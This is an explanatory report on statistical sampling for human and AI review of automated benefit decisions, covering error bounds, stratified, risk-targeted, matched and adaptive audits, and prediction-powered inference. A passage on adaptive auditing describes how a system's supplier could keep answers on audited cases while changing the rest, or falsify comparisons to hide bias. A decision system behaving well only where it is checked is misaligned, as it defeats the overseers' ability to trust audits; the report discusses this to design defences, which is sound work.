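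*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, covers how thoroughly researchers looked for harm as well as how many patients they studied. If reviewers of AI decisions notice only 80% of the errors in the decisions they check, 10,000 reviews that find no errors provide as much evidence as 8,000 reviews that would catch every error, and the upper limit on the error rate rises from 300 to 375 per million.

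### Small groups can escape review

Suppose that 200 of the million claims come from people with a pension from one particular foreign country, and that the system misreads the rule for that pension and refuses all of them. Each claim has a 99% chance of staying out of the sample, so the chance that no reviewer sees any of them is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

There is a further 27% chance that reviewers see exactly one of the 200 claims. They would notice that this decision was wrong, but they would have no second case to suggest that the cause was the rule rather than something in the file. If the system misreads the rule in only half of the 200 claims, the chance that reviewers see none of the errors rises to 37%.

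An agency usually handles many kinds of claim. If its caseload consisted of 5,000 kinds with 200 claims each, reviewers would see no claims from about 670 kinds in a typical year. The estimate of the overall error rate would still be accurate, because the reviewed kinds represent the missing ones. But the agency would know nothing about how the system treats the roughly 134,000 people with the kinds of claim that were missed.

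Even at a higher review rate, a random sample can miss small groups of decisions entirely. According to a report for ACUS, the US Board of Veterans' Appeals randomly sampled 5% of its original decisions for more than 15 years. At that rate, the chance that no decision in a group of 200 is reviewed is about 1 in 28,000, but for a group of 40 it is 13%.

According to the same report, simple random samples are inefficient for examining specific issues, and reviewers may spend too much time on types of cases known to have low error rates. A stratified sample, which sets aside some reviews for each kind of claim, can guarantee that small groups get attention.

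### Comparing decisions takes far more reviews

An agency can sometimes spot inconsistency among human officials without opening any files. The report for ACUS describes two judges in the same Social Security hearing office, with the same claimant population. One granted 89% of disability claims and the other 19%. The agency records every outcome, so this comparison needs no sample. Copies of one model do not differ from each other in this lasting way, so reviewers have to compare the model's decisions in similar cases.

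At a review rate of 1%, the chance that reviewers open both files of a given pair is only 1 in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). A group of m like cases contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so a group of 50 contains 1,225. The expected number of reviewed pairs is

1,225 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.12

In a year, about 91% of such groups will yield no comparison at all. A million decisions contain 20,000 groups of 50, however, and together they yield about 2,450 reviewed pairs. That is enough for a reasonable estimate of the disagreement rate. If 4% of the pairs disagree, the 95% interval runs from roughly 3.2% to 4.8%. (The true interval is somewhat wider, because three reviewed files from one group make three overlapping pairs.)

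The estimate is much less precise for small groups. Five like cases form only ten pairs, so the expected number of reviewed pairs per group is 0.001. The 200,000 groups of five in a million decisions yield about 200 reviewed pairs. If 8 of these disagree, the estimated disagreement rate is again 4%, but the Wilson interval runs from 2.0% to 7.7%.

The table assumes in each row that the whole caseload consists of groups of one size.

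| Like cases in each group | Chance that reviewers see none | Chance that they see two or more | Expected pairs per group | Expected pairs in the whole sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 0.1% | 0.001 | 200 |
| 50 | 61% | 9% | 0.12 | 2,450 |
| 200 | 13% | 60% | 2.0 | 9,950 |
| 1,000 | Under 0.01% | Over 99.9% | 50 | 49,950 |

Random review can estimate how inconsistent a system is overall, but it will rarely find the inconsistency in a particular group. If a system approves 25 of 50 similar claims and refuses the other 25, it is as inconsistent as it can be on a group of that size. Reviewers can notice this only if they open at least one approval and at least one refusal. If each claim has a 1% chance of review, the chance that they open at least one of the 25 approvals is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22%. The chance is the same for the refusals, so the chance of both is about 5%. For a group of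 five with three approvals and two refusals, it is about 0.06%.

Reviewers may miss an inconsistency between two cases even when both files are in the sample, because two reviewers may handle them months apart, neither knowing that the other file exists. The 2,450 pairs are useful only if the agency records the relevant facts of each reviewed case and searches those records for matches.

Raising the review rate helps more with comparisons than with single decisions, because the number of reviewed pairs grows with the square of the rate. Doubling the rate to 2% would produce about 9,800 pairs from groups of 50. But the agency would need to review about 9% of all decisions, or about 90,000 files, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least two cases in any given group. That would occupy about 27 full-time reviewers. With a matched sample, in which it selects similar cases together, the agency could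 make the same comparisons using far fewer files.

### How many faulty decisions go out before reviewers catch one

Suppose that a software update introduces a fault, and that from then on the system gets every claim of a certain kind wrong. Reviewers open 1% of these decisions and notice the fault in 80% of the files they open. The chance that they catch any one faulty decision is therefore

q = 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008

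Let E be the expected number of faulty decisions up to and including the first one caught. The system always issues at least one. With probability 1 − q, reviewers miss it, and the agency is back where it started, with E more to come on average. So

E = 1 + (1 − q)E

and solving for E gives 1/q, which is 125. The actual number varies widely around this average. Half the time, reviewers catch the fault within the first 87 faulty decisions, but one time in twenty they miss more than 370 in a row.

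This average is the same however common the fault is, but rarer faults take longer to catch on average. A fault that affects 20,000 claims a year produces 125 wrong decisions in a little over two days. One that affects 200 claims a year takes seven and a half months to produce as many, and has a 20% chance of going uncaught for a full year. For a fault that affects 20 people a year, the average wait is more than six years. Systems and rules will probably have changed by then, so random review may never find it.

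The calculation also assumes that reviewers check each file as soon as the system issues its decision. If a backlog delays each review by a month, the fault that affects 20,000 claims a year will produce about 1,700 more wrong decisions before anyone can notice it.

A reviewer can catch a faulty decision without discovering the fault that caused it. In the running example, 5% of all decisions are wrong, and reviewers who notice 80% of the errors in their sample record about 400 a year, or more than one a day. The first error from a new fault will look like any other recorded error. If the agency investigates only after it has seen three errors of the same kind, the expected number of faulty decisions rises from 125 to 375. The number also depends on whether reviewers record errors in enough detail for someone to see that three are of the same kind.

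### Shared errors, scattered errors and clustered samples

The same number of errors can be spread across the caseload or concentrated in one kind of claim. Suppose the million claims fall into 50 kinds of 20,000 each, and two systems each get 20,000 claims wrong, or 2%. One system has a shared error and gets every claim of one kind wrong. The other makes scattered errors and gets 2% of each kind wrong.

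With either system, reviewers will find about 200 errors in a simple random sample of 10,000, and the 95% interval for the error rate will be about 1.7% to 2.3%. Every claim has the same chance of being selected, whatever its kind, so concentrated errors do not make the estimate less precise.

The first system's mistakes are more useful, however, because all 200 concern one kind of claim. Reviewers can identify the cause, and the agency can look for the other 19,800 people affected. The 200 scattered mistakes may have nothing in common, so they may not help the agency find the other 19,800.

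Comparing like cases gives the opposite result. Two like claims disagree 3.9% of the time in the system with scattered errors but never in the system with the shared error, so an agency that relied only on comparisons would miss the shared error.

Simple random samples are inconvenient because a reviewer may need to know the rules for all 50 kinds of claim. An agency might instead sample in clusters, picking ten kinds at random and reviewing 1,000 claims of each. Statistics Canada notes that clustering reduces the cost of collecting data but may make estimates less precise, because units in the same cluster tend to resemble each other.

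This makes no difference for the system with scattered errors, because each kind has the same error rate. For the system with the shared error, there is an 80% chance that the faulty kind is not among the ten selected. The reviewers then find no errors in 10,000 files, and wrongly applying the rule of three gives a maximum of 300 errors when there are 20,000. In the other 20% of cases, the faulty kind is selected and all 1,000 of its reviewed claims are wrong, so the estimated error rate is 10%, five times the true figure. The estimate would be right on average over many samples, but the agency draws only one, and both possible results are far from the true rate.

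The reason is that the agency has really made ten observations. Once a reviewer has seen one claim of the faulty kind, the other 999 add no information about the error rate, because they are all wrong too. With clusters of equal size, the effective number of reviews is approximately

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of files reviewed, m is the number in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same cluster. With a ρ of 1, as with the shared error, 10,000 reviews in clusters of 1,000 are worth ten. With a ρ of 0, they are worth the full 10,000. A correlation of only 0.01 already reduces them to about 910.

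Miller measured this effect on published language model tests whose questions come in related groups. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error was about three times as large as the usual formula gives, so the test was about as precise as one with a ninth as many unrelated questions. On another reading test, the standard error was only 10% larger than the formula gives.

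Miller recommends a corrected formula that adds up the correlations within each cluster. It works well with many clusters, but Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals, too, are unreliable when the data set is small. The formula could not have helped the agency that picked ten kinds and missed the faulty one. A sample without errors has no correlations to measure, so the corrected standard error is also zero.

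Repeated runs of one file also form a cluster. Once a reviewer has worked out the right answer to a file, the agency can run the system on it again and check the new decision with almost no extra work. But five runs each of 2,000 files give less information than single runs of 10,000 different files. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, treats such runs as clustered. In an example by Miller where the difficulty of questions varies evenly from impossible to trivial, a second run of every question reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. The reduction comes entirely from averaging out the system's random variation. If most files get the same decision on every run, five runs tell the agency little more about the error rate than one.

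## Choosing which decisions to review

A simple random sample of 10,000 decisions gives an agency a good estimate of its overall error rate, but it rarely includes two similar cases and can miss a small group entirely. An agency can find far more errors or inconsistencies with the same number of reviews if it selects decisions differently. How it selects them also determines what it can conclude about the decisions nobody reviews.

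| Design | What the agency needs | What reviewers open | What the agency can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | A list of all decisions | Any decision, with equal chances | The overall error rate |
| Stratified | The kind of each case | A set number of each kind | The error rate of each kind, and overall |
| Risk-targeted | A risk score for each decision | The decisions with the highest scores | The error rate among those decisions only |
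| Matched | The relevant facts of each case | Like cases, side by side | How often like cases get different decisions |
| Adaptive | The results of the reviews so far | Cases from the groups that look worst | Whether some group falls below a set standard |

### Stratified samples

To draw a stratified sample, the agency divides its caseload into groups and picks decisions at random from each. If there are 5,000 kinds of claim with 200 claims each, a simple random sample of 10,000 misses about 670 kinds, while a stratified sample of the same size, with two claims of each kind, misses none. If the system wrongly refuses every claim of one kind, both reviewed decisions will be wrong, which suggests that the rule is the cause. If it wrongly refuses half of them, the stratified sample has a 75% chance of including at least one error, compared with 63% for the simple random sample.

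This only works for groups that the agency's records can identify. If the records show that a claimant has a pension but not which country pays it, claimants with pensions from a particular country can still go unreviewed.

The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) samples its benefits separately. *Fraud and error in the benefit system, Financial Year Ending (FYE) 2025* reports that DWP drew about 12,900 claims at random, or 0.05% of all claims for the benefits it measured that year. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) explains that DWP measures five or six benefits a year and carries forward earlier fraud and error rates for the others. If it has never measured a benefit, it typically assumes the rate of a similar one. A serious problem with such a benefit would not show up in the official estimate.

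Separate estimates also help to explain changes in the average. Overpayments of Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, fell from 9.7% of spending to 8.5% in 2025–26. The rate across all benefits fell by only 0.1 percentage points, partly because Universal Credit has a high rate and its share of spending grew. (These figures measure money and not decisions, and most of the Universal Credit overpayments were due to fraud by claimants.)

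### What risk-targeted review leaves out

In risk-targeted review, a model or a set of rules scores each decision for signs of error, and reviewers check those with the highest scores. Suppose the score flags 100,000 of an agency's 1,000,000 decisions, and that 14% of the flagged decisions and 4% of the others are wrong. That makes 50,000 errors, or 5% of all decisions, as in the earlier examples. If reviewers check 10,000 flagged decisions, they find about 1,400 errors, nearly three times as many as in a simple random sample of the same size.

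But the reviewers learn nothing about the other 900,000 decisions. The flagged group contains about 14,000 errors, and the rest could contain anywhere from none to 900,000, so the overall error rate could be anything from 1.4% to 91.4%.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. If reviewers find errors in 14% of flagged decisions this year and 10% next year, the system may have improved, or the score used to flag decisions may have become worse at predicting the system's errors.

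### Weighting the results

An agency can favour risky decisions and still estimate its overall error rate, provided that every decision has some chance of review and the agency knows what that chance was. The inverse-probability estimator, which the statisticians Horvitz and Thompson published in general form in 1952, is

estimated number of errors = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

where the sum runs over the reviewed decisions, yᵢ is 1 if decision i is wrong and 0 if it is right, and πᵢ is the chance that decision i had of being selected. A wrong decision with a 5% chance of selection counts as 20 errors, because on average 19 others like it stayed out of the sample.

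In the example, the agency might split its 10,000 reviews equally between flagged and other decisions.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Reviewed | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of selection | 5% | 0.56% | |
| Errors found | 700 | 200 | 900 |
| Each error counts as | 20 | 180 | |
| Estimated errors | 14,000 | 36,000 | 50,000 |

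The unweighted result would be 900 errors in 10,000 files, or 9%, which is almost twice the true rate. The weighted result is 5%.

The estimator is right on average because each wrong decision has a chance πᵢ of adding 1/πᵢ to the total, so its expected contribution is 1. Weighting cannot correct the bias in a purely risk-targeted sample, because wrong decisions with no chance of selection never add to the total.

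The next table shows what the agency gains and loses as it moves reviews from random selection to flagged decisions.

| Flagged decisions reviewed | Others reviewed | Errors found | Margin on the overall error rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 (simple random) | About 9,000 | 500 | ±0.43 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 900 | ±0.50 |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 1,300 | ±1.1 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 1,400 | No estimate possible |

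Splitting reviews equally between the flagged group and the remaining decisions finds 80% more errors than a simple random sample, with little loss of precision. If only 1,000 reviews are outside the flagged group, each error found there represents 900 in the estimate of total errors, so finding 45 instead of 40 raises the estimate by 4,500. Even so, moving those 1,000 reviews to the flagged group would find only about 100 more errors and make it impossible to estimate the total.

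The agency has to record each decision's chance of selection when it draws the sample. If reviewers swap long files for short ones, the real chances are unknown and the weights are wrong. Some decisions can enter the sample by two routes. If a decision has a 5% chance of selection for its risk score and a separate 1% chance of random selection, its overall chance is 1 − 0.95 × 0.99, or 5.95%.

Reviewing some decisions at random also helps the agency improve its risk score. If the agency retrains its scoring model only on decisions that the model flagged, it may never learn about types of error that the model misses.

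### The UK's machine-selected benefit reviews

DWP is now testing machine selection on its Targeted Case Review, a large programme that looks for incorrect Universal Credit claims, whether the claimant or the department caused the problem. According to DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025), staff reviewed more than a million claims between 2022 and March 2025.

The programme began with random cases. The UC Programme Board's *Targeted Case Review* (2022), an internal progress paper, mentions about 180 completed random reviews and a plan to compare their results with those of claims chosen by risk rules. *DWP's targeted case review*, an analysis by the charity Child Poverty Action Group, reports that early reviews found inaccuracies in 32% of awards. The National Audit Office noted that DWP's random samples had found a similar level, so the risk rules seem to have added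 little at that stage.

In 2024–25 reviewers found 20% of claims incorrect, below the 24% DWP had expected, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). Targeting may have been worse, or there may have been fewer errors to find, since the estimated overpayment rate for Universal Credit fell from 12.4% to 9.7% in the same year. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the first counts claims and the second counts money.

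The minister Western told Parliament in *Universal Credit* (2024) that the programme did not then use algorithm-driven risk scoring. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that in 2026 DWP was testing a machine learning model to select claims for review, with staff still making every decision. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, objects that only 21% of reviews identify payment errors, so most of the people reviewed go through an intrusive check for nothing. DWP says it must keep some of the model's criteria confidential. To learn whether the model selects claims better than the existing rules do, DWP would have to compare both with a random group.

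DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) describes such a comparison for another model, which scores requests for advances (early payments to new Universal Credit claimants). The department sends staff a mixture of high-risk requests and a control group. Staff do not see a risk rating or know whether the model picked a request. Otherwise, they might look harder at flagged requests and make the model appear better than it is. DWP says the model is about three times more effective than random selection at identifying fraud risk.

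That ratio does not show how common fraud is. A model is three times better than chance if it finds fraud in 3% of flagged requests when the true rate is 1%, or in 60% when the true rate is 20%. Schofield, then DWP's most senior official, told MPs in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (2025) that the department had no formal random programme to measure the exact proportion of fraudulent advance requests. It infers the amount from wider fraud statistics, and its estimate for 2024–25 was between £0 and £60 million. The model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 rejected requests.

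Selection for review can treat people unequally even if the final decisions are right. DWP compares how often the model flags people in each group with how often staff then reject their requests. The model flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but staff rejected flagged requests from both at equivalent rates. DWP regards this as an inconsistency, although equal rejection rates are roughly what one would expect if the flagged requests in both groups were equally risky. The results by age are more worrying, because the model flagged some age groups more often than the comparison group even though staff rejected a smaller share of their flagged requests. DWP decided to retrain the model.

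### Matched review

In matched review, the agency groups decisions by the facts its rules treat as relevant, and one reviewer reads several files from the same group side by side. If a million decisions form groups of five like cases, a simple random sample of 10,000 files contains about 200 comparable pairs. A matched sample needs only 400 files to provide that many. If the agency picks the pairs at random, it can use them to estimate the disagreement rate.

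The agency records the outcome of every decision, so software can search the whole caseload for groups that contain both approvals and refusals. The search would find a group of 50 claims split evenly between the two outcomes, which a random 1% sample would probably miss. Reviewers then open one approval and one refusal from each of these groups and work out whether the claims differ in some relevant way that the records omit, whether one of the decisions is wrong, or whether the rules allow both.

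Claims in a group that all got the same decision may share an error, so reviewers should still check some of these groups against the rules. This takes little work if the claims really are alike. If one of 50 refusals in a group turns out to be wrong, the other 49 probably are too.

The main weakness of matched review is that it misses inconsistencies when similar claims are put in different groups. For example, the two claimants describe the same difficulty in walking 20 metres in different words. If the decision system extracts the facts from their claim forms, it might record one claimant as able to walk that far and the other as unable. Their claims would then go into different groups, and each decision would look right for its group. The agency can reduce this risk by grouping claims on facts from another source, such as the claimants' answers to tick-box questions.

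### Rerunning cases automatically

An agency can also create like cases by sending a copy of a file through its decision system again. Doing this with people is expensive, and an official who sees the same file twice may remember the first decision. Software has neither problem, so an agency can rerun thousands of cases and ask reviewers to look only at those with conflicting outcomes.

Suppose that the agency's 5% error rate has two sources. On 8% of claims, the system picks at random between the right answer and the wrong one, which produces 40,000 errors. On another 1%, it always gives the same wrong answer, which produces 10,000 shared errors. The agency selects 100,000 decisions at random and reruns each of them four times. An unstable claim gets the same answer on all five runs, including the original one, with probability

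2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16

About 7,500 of the 8,000 unstable claims in the selection will therefore show a conflict. Reviewers open all 7,500 and find that the original decision was wrong in 3,750 of them. A random sample of the same size would have contained about 375 errors.

A shared error is one that all five runs repeat, so none of the 3,750 errors found where the answers differed is shared. To find shared errors, the agency should spend its remaining 2,500 reviews on a random sample of the 92,500 claims where all five answers agreed. Reviewers find about 34 errors in that sample, and each represents 37 because they checked one claim in 37. That adds about 1,250 errors, for a total of 5,000 in 100,000 decisions, or 5%. The margin of error is about ±0.43 percentage points, the same as for a simple random sample of 10,000, but reviewers find nearly 3,800 errors instead of 500.

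Results will be less impressive if the system's answers to unstable claims are not split evenly. If the system answers a claim correctly on 95% of runs, a wrong original decision will almost certainly conflict with at least one of four reruns, but so will 19% of correct decisions. Reviewers will therefore find an error in only about one in five of the conflicts they open.

The software can also run the immaterial-change test on thousands of files, editing only irrelevant details and reporting any change in the decision. This can reveal effects of wording or order that identical reruns miss. People should check a sample of the edits, since a paraphrase may accidentally alter a relevant fact. If the software runs the material-change test, for instance by raising a claimant's savings above the legal limit, the agency should instead send reviewers the files where the decision stayed the same.

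Reruns must use the original documents, instructions and model version, because otherwise the agency may be comparing two different systems. They must also run separately from the live service so that no test sends a letter or stops a payment.

### Accepting or rechecking a batch

An agency sometimes needs to decide what to do with a particular batch of decisions, such as the first week's output after a software update. Manufacturers have long handled similar choices with acceptance sampling, in which an inspector tests a few items from a delivery and accepts or rejects all of it based on the number of defects.

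An agency might review 200 randomly chosen decisions from each batch and recheck the whole batch if more than two are wrong. If the batch is large and a share p of its decisions is wrong, the chance that it passes is the chance of finding zero, one or two errors:

(1 − p)²⁰⁰ + 200p(1 − p)¹⁹⁹ + 19,900p²(1 − p)¹⁹⁸

There are 19,900 ways to choose two files from 200. At a 1% error rate, the three terms are 0.134, 0.271 and 0.272, so the batch passes about 68% of the time.

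| Share of wrong decisions in the batch | Chance that the batch passes |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 92% |
| 1% | 68% |
| 2% | 24% |
| 3% | 6% |
| 5% | 0.2% |

A pass is good evidence that the error rate is below about 3%, but the batch can still contain many errors. A batch of 20,000 decisions with a 1% error rate contains 200 wrong decisions and would probably pass.

Rechecking failed batches takes a lot of work. An agency with 1,000,000 decisions a year could divide them into 50 batches of 20,000 and review 200 decisions per batch, which would use its entire budget of 10,000 reviews. With an error rate of only 1%, about 16 of the 50 batches would fail each year by chance, and staff would have to recheck 320,000 decisions by hand. To reduce this work, the agency can tolerate more errors in the sample, use smaller batches, or identify the fault and recheck only the decisions it could have affected.

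Acceptance sampling protects claimants best if the agency holds the letters until the batch passes. The agency can also use it to check consistency, by reviewing 200 matched pairs and counting those with conflicting decisions.

### Adaptive audits and repeated looks

Reviewers who find three errors in housing claims will want to open more housing claims. This is adaptive selection, and it can find a weak spot with few reviews. But the reviewed files no longer represent the caseload, and reviewers who check after every file can stop as soon as the results look bad. An ordinary significance test allows a 5% chance of a false alarm when it is run once, at a sample size chosen in advance. If reviewers repeat the test after every file without limit, it will eventually raise a false alarm.

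Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, solve the second problem by treating the audit as a series of bets. The auditor bets against the claim that the system meets a minimum standard in every group above a certain size. At each step, the auditor picks a group, draws a random case from it and checks the answer. The auditor's money is multiplied by

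(probability of that result if the group is failing) / (probability of that result at the minimum standard)

Suppose the standard is 95% right decisions and the auditor bets that the true figure for the chosen group is 80%. A right decision multiplies the money by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. A wrong one multiplies it by 0.20/0.05, or 4. If exactly 95% of decisions are right, the average multiplier is

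0.95 × (0.80/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.20/0.05) = 0.80 + 0.20 = 1

so the auditor cannot expect to make money, and if the system is better than that, the auditor can expect to lose. Starting with £1, the chance of ever reaching £20 is then at most 1 in 20. This holds however often the auditor looks, whenever the audit stops, and however earlier results influenced the choice of the next group. If three of the first nine decisions are wrong, the auditor has 4³ × 0.84⁶, or about £23, and can conclude that the system fails the standard somewhere. Two wrong decisions could never be enough, since they turn £1 into at most £16.

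The best-performing version in the study adjusts its bets as results come in. It also splits its initial money among many possible starting points, because an auditor who is still looking for the weak spot tends to lose the early bets.

One of the two main experiments used a language model system that reads clinical notes for social circumstances that affect health, in 28 categories such as housing stability and substance use. People had annotated each of 81 notes for every category, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with them 88% of the time overall, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. Zhou and colleagues set the standard at 83%, so an audit of the average would have passed the system.

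The automated auditor was not given the category of each comparison. It used the text of each query to learn where errors were likely, and it concentrated on the weak categories. Among the methods that were not given the weak categories in advance, the best adaptive version was the most likely to detect the problem and needed the fewest annotations. The range from 58% to 100% is uncertain because each category has only 81 comparisons. The 95% interval for the lowest figure is about 47% to 68%.

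A failed audit is more informative than a passed one. Passing shows only that this auditor's strategy did not find a failing group within its budget, and a poor strategy will often miss one. In simulations with exam questions, auditors with fixed sampling plans frequently passed systems that had a planted weakness. The experiments also counted only groups that made up at least 5% of cases, so a rule that affects 200 claims in a million would be far below the minimum. Because the auditor seeks out bad results, the audit does not estimate the overall error rate, so the agency still needs a random sample for that.

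If the company that supplies a system knows which cases an outside auditor has checked, it can keep its answers to those cases and change the rest. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, consider a regulator that measures the gap in approval rates between two groups. In their example, the regulator gets an accurate estimate by checking a random half of one group, but the company can then shift the gap by up to 50 percentage points by changing its answers to the unchecked cases. They show that the regulator can prevent this by choosing cases whose answers limit how the system can behave on the others. Their method assumes that the regulator knows what family of models the system belongs to, which is plausible for a simple scoring formula but much less so for a language model that reads free text.

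*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) presents a method in which the auditor compares cases from different groups to learn where the system favours one over another, without reconstructing the system. A variant still works if the owner falsifies some comparisons to hide a disparity, as long as the chance of falsification is below one half. An agency that buys its decision system has a simpler way to guard against good behaviour that is limited to reviewed cases, which is to draw the review sample from decisions already issued. Nobody then knows, when a decision is made, whether it will be reviewed.

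## Using AI reviewers to extend human review

Even a well-chosen sample covers only a small share of a large caseload. An AI reviewer, an AI model that checks a decision system's decisions, can cover all of it. In one arrangement, the AI reviewer gives a verdict on every decision and people check a random sample of them. The agency measures how far the AI and human verdicts differ on that sample and uses the difference to correct the AI reviewer's bias.

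### Correcting the AI reviewer with a human sample

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. The estimate has two parts:

estimated error rate = (1/N) Σ fᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)

The first sum runs over all N decisions, and the second over the n decisions that people also checked. The AI verdict fᵢ is 1 if the AI reviewer marks decision i as wrong and 0 otherwise, and yᵢ is the human verdict, coded the same way.

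Suppose the AI reviewer flags 70,000 of 1,000,000 decisions, or 7%. In a random sample of 1,000 decisions, it flagged 68 and people found 48 errors, so the human rate was 2 percentage points lower than the AI's. Subtracting those 2 points from 7% gives a corrected estimate of 5%. The human reviews alone would give 4.8%. The corrected estimate is slightly higher because the sample had a smaller share of flagged decisions than the full caseload, and so probably a slightly smaller share of errors too.

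The correction works however biased the AI reviewer is, because the average difference in a random sample is, on average, the same as in the whole caseload. The quality of the AI reviewer affects only the precision of the estimate. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, give a formula for the variance, which for a large caseload comes very close to

variance ≈ Var(y − f) / n

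Because the average AI verdict covers every decision, it adds almost no sampling error. The remaining error comes from variation in the n differences between human and AI verdicts, whereas an estimate from human reviews alone has a variance of Var(y)/n.

Suppose 5% of decisions are wrong and people review 1,000 of them. If AI and human verdicts differ on 2% of cases, evenly in both directions, then about 10 of the 1,000 files contain an error that only the person found and another 10 have a flag that the person rejected. The differences average 0 and have a variance of 0.02. The 95% margins are

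people alone: 1.96 × √(0.0475/1,000) = 1.35 percentage points

people and AI: 1.96 × √(0.02/1,000) = 0.88 percentage points

People alone would need about 2,375 reviews to match the second figure, which is nearly 700 more hours of work.

The agency can get this precision without AI verdicts on all 1,000,000 decisions. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) shows how to split a budget between a cheap rater and an expensive one. If an AI check costs a thousandth of a human review, the paper's formula gives about 37 AI checks for each human review in this example. With 37,000 AI checks and 1,000 human reviews, the margin is 0.89 points. Checking the other 963,000 decisions narrows the margin by about 0.01 points, so the reason to check them is to find wrong decisions that the agency can correct.

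### When the AI reviewer makes the estimate worse

If AI and human verdicts differ on 6% of cases, again evenly in both directions, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.06/1,000), or 1.52 points. This is wider than the margin from the human sample alone, so the agency would do better to ignore the AI reviewer. The AI reviewer narrows the margin only if the verdicts differ on fewer than 4.75% of cases, a threshold equal to the variance of the human verdicts. Angelopoulos and colleagues derive nearly the same threshold, which falls slightly as AI checks become more expensive.

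When only 5% of decisions are wrong, a 6% difference means that the AI reviewer catches 40% of the errors and that 60% of its flags are false alarms. An AI reviewer that approved everything would do less damage, because all its verdicts would be 0 and the formula would return the human average.

The tuned version of the method, called PPI++, multiplies the AI verdicts by a weight λ:

estimated error rate = λ × (1/N) Σ fᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − λfᵢ)

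A weight of 1 gives the basic estimate, and a weight of 0 gives the human average. For a large caseload, the variance is smallest when the weight λ equals Cov(y, f)/Var(f), which the agency can estimate from the files that have both verdicts. The table continues the example with 1,000 human reviews, which on their own give a margin of 1.35 points.

| Cases on which AI and human verdicts differ | Margin of the basic estimate | Best weight | Margin of the tuned estimate |
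|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | ±0.88 | 0.79 | ±0.83 |
| 4% | ±1.24 | 0.58 | ±1.10 |
| 6% | ±1.52 | 0.37 | ±1.26 |
| 9.5% (the AI reviewer flags 5% at random) | ±1.91 | 0 | ±1.35 |

Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) note in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, a paper on monitoring medical AI, that with the right weight, the AI reviewer never makes the estimate less precise than human review alone. At a 6% difference, though, it improves precision only as much as about 157 extra human reviews would.

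The best weight varies a lot from task to task. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) combined people's answers to 68 survey questions with a language model's predictions of those answers. Their best weight ranged from 0 to 0.72, so for some questions the predictions were useless. An agency might also need a different weight for each kind of claim, but a kind that makes up 2% of the caseload would get only about 20 of the 1,000 reviews. Those would contain about one error, far too few to estimate a weight.

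### Using AI uncertainty to direct human review

An AI reviewer can also give a probability that a decision is wrong. Human reviews should be more informative when this probability is near 50%, because the AI's verdict is least certain there. In theory, the best chance of selecting a case for human review is proportional to the square root of the expected squared difference between the human and AI verdicts. The agency then weights each difference by the inverse of the case's chance of selection, as in other samples with unequal chances.

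Suppose AI and human verdicts differ on 11% of the 100,000 decisions where the AI reviewer is uncertain and on 1% of the other 900,000, or 2% overall. The best plan assigns about 270 of the 1,000 human reviews to the uncertain group, compared with 100 in a uniform sample. This reduces the margin of error from 0.88 to 0.76 percentage points. If the agency instead assigned 900 reviews to that group, the margin would rise to 1.78 points, which is worse than having no AI reviewer, because each difference found among the confident verdicts would represent 9,000 decisions.

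The plan also depends on the AI reviewer being more uncertain about the cases it is more likely to get wrong. Li and colleagues tested this with a post-election survey. They used a model to predict whether each respondent approved of a presidential candidate, and revealed only some of the real answers. They trained the model on little data, so its uncertainty was a poor guide to its errors. Sampling by uncertainty gave less precise and more erratic estimates than uniform sampling, because some respondents had a very small chance of selection and therefore a huge weight when chosen.

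Their remedy is to blend the two plans:

chance of review = (1 − ρ) × uncertainty-based chance + ρ × uniform chance

The method chooses ρ by predicting the variance of each possible blend, allowing for its predictions of the model's errors to be off by a set amount. If those predictions are poor, ρ moves towards 1 and the sample becomes almost uniform. With enough data to estimate ρ well, the blend is at least as precise as either plan alone, and in the survey it was more precise than both.

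Mixing the two plans in a fixed proportion may not be enough. Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, reran an earlier method that always mixes them half and half. On three real datasets and one synthetic one, uniform sampling produced intervals about as narrow as that method's, and often narrower.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, recommend starting with a simpler method, a stratified sample. This method groups cases by AI score, samples each group in proportion to its size for human review, and uses only the human verdicts in the estimate. In the 2% example, the AI reviewer flags 50,000 decisions, 80% of which are wrong. A proportional sample takes 50 of these and 950 of the rest. Its margin is 0.83 points, the same as for the tuned estimate, and the agency does not have to fit a weight.

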